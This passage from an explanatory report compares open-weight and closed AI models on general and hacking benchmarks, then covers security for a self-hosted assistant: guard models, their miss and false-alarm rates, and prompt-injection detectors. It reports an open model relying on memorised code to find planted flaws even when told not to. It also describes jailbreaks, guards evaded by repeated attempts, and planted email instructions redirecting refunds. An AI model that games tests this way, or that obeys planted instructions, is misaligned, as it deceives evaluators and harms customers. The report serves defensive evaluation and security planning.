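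Lambert finds that open models also handle long documents and conversations less well, so users have to restart their agents more often. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi scored higher on their own combined tests. This was partly because of Anthropic's software around the model and partly because public tests are a poor guide to real work. Their preference is only an anecdote, but they held it after seeing Kimi score higher. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as a possible lasting advantage for closed developers.

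### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the December standings

For four days in October, open models seemed to have almost caught up. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. The model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. No model with open or promised weights had come so close before.

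On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced the index. It kept four of the ten old tests, revised three, dropped three and added two, so that private questions or held-out answers now made up 60% of the total. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46 although the model had not changed, and the gap between them grew from 3 points to 12.

Kimi trailed furthest on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific work on a computer, where it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on HLE-Diamond, where it scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known public test, so memorized questions probably don't fully explain these gaps. But Kimi came first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming and other command-line work. It seems to be very strong at programming but less broadly capable than its closed rivals.

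Nobody outside Moonshot could download Kimi K3.1 Pro at that point. The best downloadable models, GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

These scores also depend on how much computing each model uses. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, which costs about $10 a task. At low effort it costs about $1 a task and scores 35, well below Kimi's 46. A business that can't afford maximum effort on every request may therefore find the open model closer to, or even ahead of, the closed model at the effort level it can afford.

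Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, as promised. Agent Arena ranks models using signals from people's own sessions with AI agents, such as whether the user confirms that a task is done, complains or has to correct the agent. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

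Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which keeps all models on one continuous scale so that they can be compared over time. On December 3, according to Raschka, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, was the best American open-weight model with 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

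Kimi was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The two indexes are consistent, because an open model can match the best closed model from three months ago and still be far behind today's best if closed models have improved quickly since then.

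### The forecast for December 3

A chart that circulated online around the middle of 2026 showed open models' lag on the Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the line and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026.

On that day the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. It was already 64 days behind when it was released a month earlier.

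Dborin didn't take the forecast very seriously and gave a good reason to doubt it in the same post. When Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat throughout, at just under five months. The shrinking lag on the combined index came largely from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, it had grown a little.

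Raschka's figures don't show a steady fall in the lag either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was a week shorter than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which was released more than two years earlier.

Cloutier and colleagues still see a trend in how quickly open models catch up. They argue that the lag moves in cycles. A closed developer jumps ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length before they answer, and the others work out how it did this and catch up, until the next advance. They find that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new cycle. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they count as the start of the current cycle of agents. However, there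 have been only three cycles, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the start of each one. If the current cycle began with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up took six months.

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of results on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, found that open models still hadn't matched o1-preview's advance after 11 months. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since, on both public and private tests.

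### What would settle the size of the lag

The most useful evidence would come from one organisation testing every major open and closed model on long private tasks as soon as the model was released. The organisation would need to run the open weights itself, give each model the same budget, and choose the tasks before seeing any results. CAISI already does much of this, but PortBench was the only private test of general ability in its GLM-5.2 assessment. A few more tests like it, in fields other than software, would show whether PortBench is typical.

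Kimi K3.1 Pro scores level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, so comparing the two on PortBench would be a good check on the two-month lag at release. If they also score about the same there, the lag is probably real. If Kimi does no better there than closed models from the spring, the true lag is closer to the six or eight months that CAISI found for earlier models.

Closed developers would also have to disclose when their models first reached each level, because every estimate above counts from a release date. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add months to the lag, and defenders could use some of that time if developers gave them early access.

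## How far open models trail in hacking ability

A model's general scores are a poor guide to how well it can hack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, ties with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, on a general index. But on a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scores 54% and Kimi K3 scores 32%.

Much of the difference probably comes from training. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company expected the model to get better at spotting flaws, but said the ability "developed faster than we expected" (news.baeke.info, 2026). So an open developer that trains a model for hacking may catch up much faster in hacking than in general ability.

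Hacking also involves several skills, such as finding a flaw, building an exploit for it, and moving from one machine to the next. Most tests cover only some of these skills, and a model that is good at one can be weaker at another. In CAISI's July tests, the closed model GPT-5.5 did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%, with a wide margin of error) but much worse at building exploits (40.7% against 57.2%).

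### The two main tests

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models can exploit flaws that are already known. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model gets a copy of V8 that contains the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

The test awards up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much the exploit lets an attacker do. A model earns the fewest points for making V8 crash. It earns more if its exploit can read and change memory it shouldn't have access to, and more still if the exploit can choose which instruction V8 runs next. It earns the most for arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like. The test software runs each exploit to score it, so a model earns nothing for only describing an attack.

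Testers usually report the percentage of available points a model earned, which is not necessarily the percentage of exploits it built. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% without completing any exploits.

The UK AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to work through the steps without help. Each run ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The usual score is the average step the model reaches over ten runs.

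A long attack like this tests planning as well as hacking. If a model stops at step 11, the score doesn't show whether it didn't know how to do step 12 or lost track of what it was doing.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The UK AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability in July 2026. Besides the simulated networks, the institute used 70 shorter tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed little security knowledge, and eight would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

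On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The institute's range of four to seven months comes from these two results.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than that range suggests. It was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on long attacks. On the simulated network, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

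Open models from January to September 2025 trailed by six to ten months in the institute's internal tests. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the newer range overlaps with this one and covers only two models. The institute also considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has only a few networks.

Other testers got similar results for GLM-5.2. CAISI rated it equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, but found a lag of six months in general ability. The safety nonprofit SaferAI placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

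The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK institute had measured. The institute warned that its results didn't show whether open models would make similar jumps.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the first big test of this. The British and American institutes examined it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and described the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

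Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The best closed models did so in six or seven runs out of ten, so they were much more reliable, but an attacker who can try again may need only one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

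A model that couldn't complete any browser exploit could still sometimes take over a network. The network was designed with a route for the attacker, and following it requires nothing as difficult as a V8 exploit. Real criminals also often get in through stolen passwords and badly configured machines, so poor ExploitBench scores shouldn't reassure a company with weak defences.

These results were preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

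### GLM-5.3

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced a much stronger model, GLM-5.3. It reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find flaws in code and prove that they exist. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5, scored 83.8%, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. These scores are within one point of each other, so CyberGym may no longer separate the best models, much like the saturated science tests in the previous section.

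Z.ai's ExploitBench results show a clearer difference. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score, but Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%.

As further evidence, Z.ai cited the 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and that some were about 40 years old. Such counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws people have checked. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the CyberGym researchers' own search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, but when they checked the crashes by hand, they confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Z.ai may have filtered its list more carefully before publishing it.

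CAISI published an assessment on September 17 that found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's report followed on September 29. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at building exploits, presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once and never completed the other ten. In the three it completed, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, operated remote desktops on other machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's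 tests. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests that open models trail closed ones by at most about eight months. The gap could be shorter, because GLM-5.3 may also have matched some later closed models.

In October, Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into one index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That lag is longer than the four-month average Epoch AI found in general ability, but CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 trailed less in hacking than in general ability, so neither lag is consistently longer.

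### Level with April, well behind June

Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview can sound as if open models have caught up. The ExploitBench scores show why they haven't:

| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |
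| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Anthropic's best score on this test rose by about 21 points between April and June. GLM-5.3 came close to the April score in August, but newer closed models were already far ahead by then. GLM-5.3 was therefore between four and five months behind in time and about 24 points behind in score. When closed models are improving quickly, the same lag in months leaves a much bigger gap in ability.

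The difference is even larger for complete exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models had averaged 20 in July.

Epoch's estimate of six or seven months is longer than four to five months, probably because its index covers more than ExploitBench. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. SC Media notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests. GLM-5.3 seems to be unusually good at the kinds of task that Z.ai trained it on, so defenders shouldn't assume that it matches Mythos Preview at everything.

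Defenders are better off planning around the shortest credible estimate of the gap. A company whose customers use Chrome has to prepare for the exploits GLM-5.3 can build, even if the model is eight months behind at attacking networks.

### How a bad setup can hide an ability

The first score Japan's AI safety institute got for GLM-5.3 was badly misleading. On October 2, the institute had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, and the new model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute later rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing exploit code.

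The testers read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never sent an exploit to the scoring tool. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges. The harness around the model seemed to be at fault. The testers changed three settings at once. They sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, kept the reasoning it returned as part of the conversation, and explicitly switched on its reasoning mode.

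GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34, almost 14 times its first score. GLM-5.2 improved only from 2.80 to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22 in the earlier round. The institute couldn't tell which of the three settings had caused the improvement.

This error was easy to catch because a new model had scored far below its predecessor. If the wrong settings had cut GLM-5.3's score by only a third, it would still have beaten GLM-5.2, and perhaps nobody would have looked at the logs. The UK institute says its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it didn't look for the best setup for each one. Attackers have a strong reason to look for it, and they can keep trying for years with the same weights.

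Differences in setup may also explain why the American figures for GLM-5.2 differ. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% on July 8, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported 24% two weeks later. Neither document explains the change. For the first figure, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench and a compressed copy of the model, and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint assessment doesn't describe how the institutes ran GLM-5.2.

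Chance could explain the difference, but only just. CAISI's first figure has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second is equally uncertain, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 20 times. Z.ai reports 24.4% for the same model, and Japan's institute got 17.5% before it changed its settings and 21.0% afterwards. Anyone comparing ExploitBench scores from different testers should therefore ignore differences of a few points. None of these figures would put GLM-5.2 ahead of Kimi K3, let alone Mythos Preview.

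### What an attack costs

Open models are also cheaper to use. Using the developers' advertised prices, the UK institute calculated that a full run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and V4 Pro, at $0.28.

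For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts help if the model fails at random, since one may succeed, but they don't help much if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 took 74.5 hours and an estimated $679 to attempt all 41 flaws, according to 日本時事新聞. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven, so each working exploit cost about $97, including the cost of the failed attempts. Anthropic says the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash put together a reliable attack on Chrome for less, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, as Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026) reports.

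These prices are for access bought from a developer. Attackers who run the model themselves to avoid monitoring have to pay for hardware or steal access to someone else's, so their costs could be very different. But cost is unlikely to stop a criminal group that can already build exploits with a model.

### How far the tests resemble real attacks

"The Last Ones" is a simulation with no defenders, so a model faces no consequences for suspicious activity. On a well-run company network, security software would flag such activity, and staff might cut the model off. The results are therefore more relevant to a small business that doesn't monitor its network than to a large bank.

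ExploitBench also runs V8 by itself, while Chrome runs it inside a sandbox, a barrier that limits what the code in a web page can do to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes control of V8 usually still has to get through the sandbox, so a perfect ExploitBench score doesn't prove that a model can take over someone's laptop.

Contamination is a problem here too, because all 41 flaws are public, as are many of the patches and explanations. To study how this works, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to, so testers can't solve the problem with an instruction.

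Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so both kinds of model look better at discovering flaws than they are. It isn't clear that this changes the lag between them. Memory matters less for judging the danger of exploits for known flaws, because attackers can use those exploits against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

### The lag that attackers see

The American and British testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards before measuring the models' hacking ability. That is the right way to measure how long defenders have to prepare, because the selected defenders who get early access may have fewer restrictions. But an ordinary criminal with a Claude or ChatGPT account gets the model with those safeguards on.

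For that criminal, the open model may already be the better tool. Mythos 5 scores much higher than GLM-5.3, but only Anthropic's chosen partners can use it. The closed models that anyone can buy have classifiers that may block an attack partway through. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's test of its safeguards, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. A lag of several months therefore doesn't mean that attackers are several months behind, because it may reflect only what the best closed models could do without safeguards.

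### Who did the testing

Several of these testers have an interest in the results. Z.ai benefits if its model looks impressive, Anthropic competes with open models, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China.

Their main findings still agree. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is equivalent to 8.7 points out of 16, and Japan's institute, which isn't selling a model, measured 8.34. CAISI's figure was about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute generally allowed only one. Z.ai also published results showing its model well behind Mythos 5, a gap it had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

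How far GLM-5.3 trails is less certain for attacks on whole networks than for building exploits, because there is less agreement about long attacks and the evidence for GLM-5.3 on them comes mainly from Irregular.

### Tests that would narrow the range

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models range from about four to eight months, partly because each tester used different tasks. One tester could narrow that range by running GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview and the closed models from early 2026 on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". The tester would need to try several harnesses for each model and read the logs, as Japan's institute did, and should publish results with the closed models' safeguards on and off.

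Testers could rule out memorization by using flaws that maintainers had only just discovered and not yet made public, because no model could have seen them in training. They could also use a simulated network with working alarms and a team trying to stop the attack, to measure how many of the 32 steps a model could still complete.

The most useful result would be an ExploitBench score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. If open models stayed four to five months behind, one of them should have reached Mythos 5's 78% by about November. A much lower score for Kimi might only mean that Moonshot, unlike Z.ai, hadn't trained its model for hacking, so Z.ai's next GLM model would need to be tested too.

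## Why security controls are harder to add to a self-hosted model

Suppose the travel agency moves its assistant from a closed service to an open-weight model on its own server. The assistant still answers customers' emails and changes their bookings, but the agency has lost several protections that the vendor used to run.

The agency can replace some of the vendor's security controls in an afternoon with free software. It can't replicate others, because they relied on the vendor seeing traffic from thousands of companies. The most important control against an email containing malicious instructions is a limit on what the assistant may do, and the agency was always responsible for setting that limit.

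| Control | On the closed service | After the move | What the agency can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Vendor trains and updates them | Agency tests the ones that came with the weights | The vendor's continuing work on them |
| Input and output classifiers | Vendor runs them | Agency installs and tunes a guard model | The vendor's own classifiers |
| Monitoring | Vendor watches all its customers' traffic | Agency watches its own traffic | Spotting one attacker across many customers |
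| Identity checks and bans | Vendor checks the agency, and the agency checks its customers | Agency does both | A ban that covers other companies too |
| Patching and rollback | Vendor changes the model for everyone | Agency finds, tests and installs fixes | Fixes that need no work from the agency |
| Logging | Vendor and agency each keep records | Agency keeps all the records | A second copy that an intruder at the agency can't delete |
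| Tool permissions | Agency sets them | Agency sets them | Nothing |

### Refusals and filters

The protection provided by a downloaded model's own refusals depends on the model and the subject. In its July tests, CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

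In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an older open model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

The agency can test refusals like these, but it can't do much to improve them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, two governments and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Even so, Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works broadly. A small business can't put in that much effort, and it would have to start again with each new model.

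*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems but had to leave out Anthropic's classifiers, because outside companies can't install them in their own products. The agency therefore needs a guard model, and it has to decide what the guard should flag and what happens to flagged emails.

### Monitoring, identity checks and bans

If someone emails the same hidden instruction once to each of 200 travel agencies, an agency that hosts its own model sees one odd email. A vendor that serves 100 of the agencies could see the instruction 100 times in an hour and block it for its other customers.

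A self-hosting builder can't reproduce that advantage, although vendors may not always use it. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic describe is mostly for dangerous misuse such as hacking, and a vendor might never notice a scheme to steal hotel refunds. Agencies could share samples of the attacks they receive, as banks do with fraud, but somebody would have to organise this.

Losing the vendor's identity checks matters less than it seems, because the vendor knew only the agency's account. Someone who sends the agency a poisoned email has no account with the vendor, so the vendor can't ban them. The agency therefore has to work out whether an email comes from the customer who made the booking, wherever the model runs. After the move, it also has to check the identity of its own staff and programs at the gateway.

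Vendors' checks have limits too. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models in June, the company had no way to check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

### Patching, logging and permissions

A vendor that finds a weakness in a hosted model can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. After the agency moves to a self-hosted model, someone there has to hear about the problem, download the corrected version, check that the assistant still handles refunds properly, and install it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer can stop offering the flawed model for download, which at least slows its spread. The agency also has to fix any flaws in the model files and the server software.

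Self-hosting does, however, make it easier to go back to an earlier version. If the agency has kept the old files, it can return to last week's model in minutes. A customer of a closed service can do that only while the vendor still offers the old version.

Self-hosting can also improve the agency's logs. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that closed developers usually hide a model's raw reasoning from users. With a self-hosted model, the agency can record the reasoning along with every email and command, which may help it find out why the assistant sent a refund to a stranger. But the agency needs someone to read these logs, and because they will be full of passport numbers, it also has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

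Tool permissions are the agency's responsibility on both systems. The agency could let the assistant open only the booking of the customer who wrote in, pay refunds only to the original card, and send replies only to the address in the booking. It could also require staff to approve any refund above €500. Ordinary code outside the model should enforce these rules, because a hidden instruction might cause the model to break them.

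A stricter design separates reading from acting. The model reads the email and fills in a form with a booking number and a new date. Ordinary code then checks the form against the customer's record and makes the change. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the model can't carry it out, because the form has no field for it. However, the assistant can then handle only the requests for which someone has written a form.

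### How guard models work

Most guard models are small language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. *TRACE* (2026) lists guards with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on about 14,000 examples in 2023, while Alibaba used 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

The guard labels an email or a draft reply by comparing it with a set of forbidden categories, such as violence or fraud. Guards differ in how much the builder has to decide. Llama Guard comes with its own categories. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and the builder chooses whether to treat it as harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy and reasons about whether the text breaks it. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy. The agency could write a rule against emails that ask for another customer's details, but it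 would then have to test whether the guard applies the rule correctly.

Some guards give a probability instead of a label, and the builder sets the threshold for flagging a response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes one set-up in which the guard scores each piece of a response as the model writes it. The guard flags the response if any piece scores at least 0.91 or three in a row score at least 0.86. A lower threshold would catch more harmful responses but also flag more harmless ones.

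Even a perfect guard of this kind wouldn't stop all fraud, because it analyzes only the text. A fraudster can send the same "Please cancel my booking and refund me" as the real customer, so the agency's booking software has to check whose booking it is.

### Most alerts are false

Attacks are rarer than ordinary requests, so even a good guard is frustrating to use. For example, a large support service might receive one million requests a day, of which 0.1% are malicious. If its guard catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones each day.

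The guard catches 950 of the 1,000 malicious requests and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts that day, or about 9%, are real.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the malicious share of requests, c is the share of malicious requests the guard catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags. When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f. Catching every malicious request instead of 95% would barely change the 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If attacks were ten times rarer and the guard stayed the same, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real.

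Checking each alert for one minute would take 182 hours a day, or about 23 people working full time. Running the guard costs very little by comparison. At the rates Waibl and colleagues measured, the largest Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 per million requests when handling them one at a time, and about $4 when handling them in batches.

If the much smaller travel agency receives 2,000 emails a day, the same rates would produce about 22 alerts, two of them real, and one employee could check them all in a morning. The agency could let the assistant answer a flagged email but not change a booking until someone has reviewed the email. A false alarm would then delay a customer's request instead of blocking it.

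The 50 missed requests are more worrying than they look because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the guard, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, and those who have downloaded the same guard can practise against it first.

### Tests of guard models

The 95% in that calculation is close to the best published result. Waibl and colleagues, who don't sell guards, tested three of the best-known ones on 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, then on a similar set of responses:

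| Guard model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |

A guard that flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in the test could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean nearly 13,000 false alarms a day in the large service above. By the same statistical method, testers would need almost 4,000 harmless requests with no flags to show that the rate was below 0.1%. The test also left out borderline requests, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

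Qwen3Guard's score is based on counting "controversial" requests as harmful. If the builder lets those through, it catches only 82.3% of harmful requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a general model, can do the same job with a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It caught 93.5% of harmful requests and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones, but took almost four times as long as Qwen3Guard.

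Other tests found many more misses. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 63.6% of harmful requests and only 52.5% of harmful responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* also found that responses were harder to judge than requests, but in the table above, Llama Guard 4 did better on responses. One likely reason is that Waibl and colleagues used artificial responses and rewrote them in a way that removed many of the hedges that can make a harmful answer look innocent.

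In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. It also wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts, far more than in the other test. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, an older guard, caught only 21.8% of all harmful prompts.

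One explanation is contamination, because guard developers may have trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts were also a different kind of problem, since many were polite business requests with a hidden purpose. For example, someone who claimed to work for a supplier asked how to reach its database. A company with suppliers could not use a guard that flagged all such messages. The sample was small, and Young wrote prompts that seemed likely to get through, so 33.8% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, though it may be closer to what a determined fraudster would experience.

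Two of the guards in Young's test sometimes answered harmful requests instead of labelling them. NVIDIA's did this in 13.6% of its responses. Builders can make this harmless by having the application accept only the expected labels and treat any other output as a flag.

A guard's performance can also vary widely with the subject. ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard from Google, caught only 18.3% of harmful requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), it blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and wrongly blocked 1.3% of harmless ones. The smallest Llama Guard 3 blocked about as many harmful queries but 6.4% of the harmless ones. In Young's test, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instruction template around the prompt. The agency therefore can't rely on figures from someone else's test and needs to measure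 the guard on a few thousand of its own old emails, with some attacks added.

For a support assistant, filters that look for planted instructions matter more than filters for harmful subjects. PIGuard, a small detector built for this, caught 92.1% of injection attempts in two public collections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. That is a very good result, but both collections are at least two years old, and the test didn't involve an agent with tools. The jailbreak detectors tested all flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests that were merely phrased like jailbreaks, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 81.9%.

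Guards are improving and getting smaller. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged 90.9 out of 100 across seven collections of requests, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Of the open guards compared, only the larger version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored higher. A guard of that 0.8-billion-parameter size needs very little hardware, so a small business could run one alongside its main model.

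### How easily attackers manipulate open models

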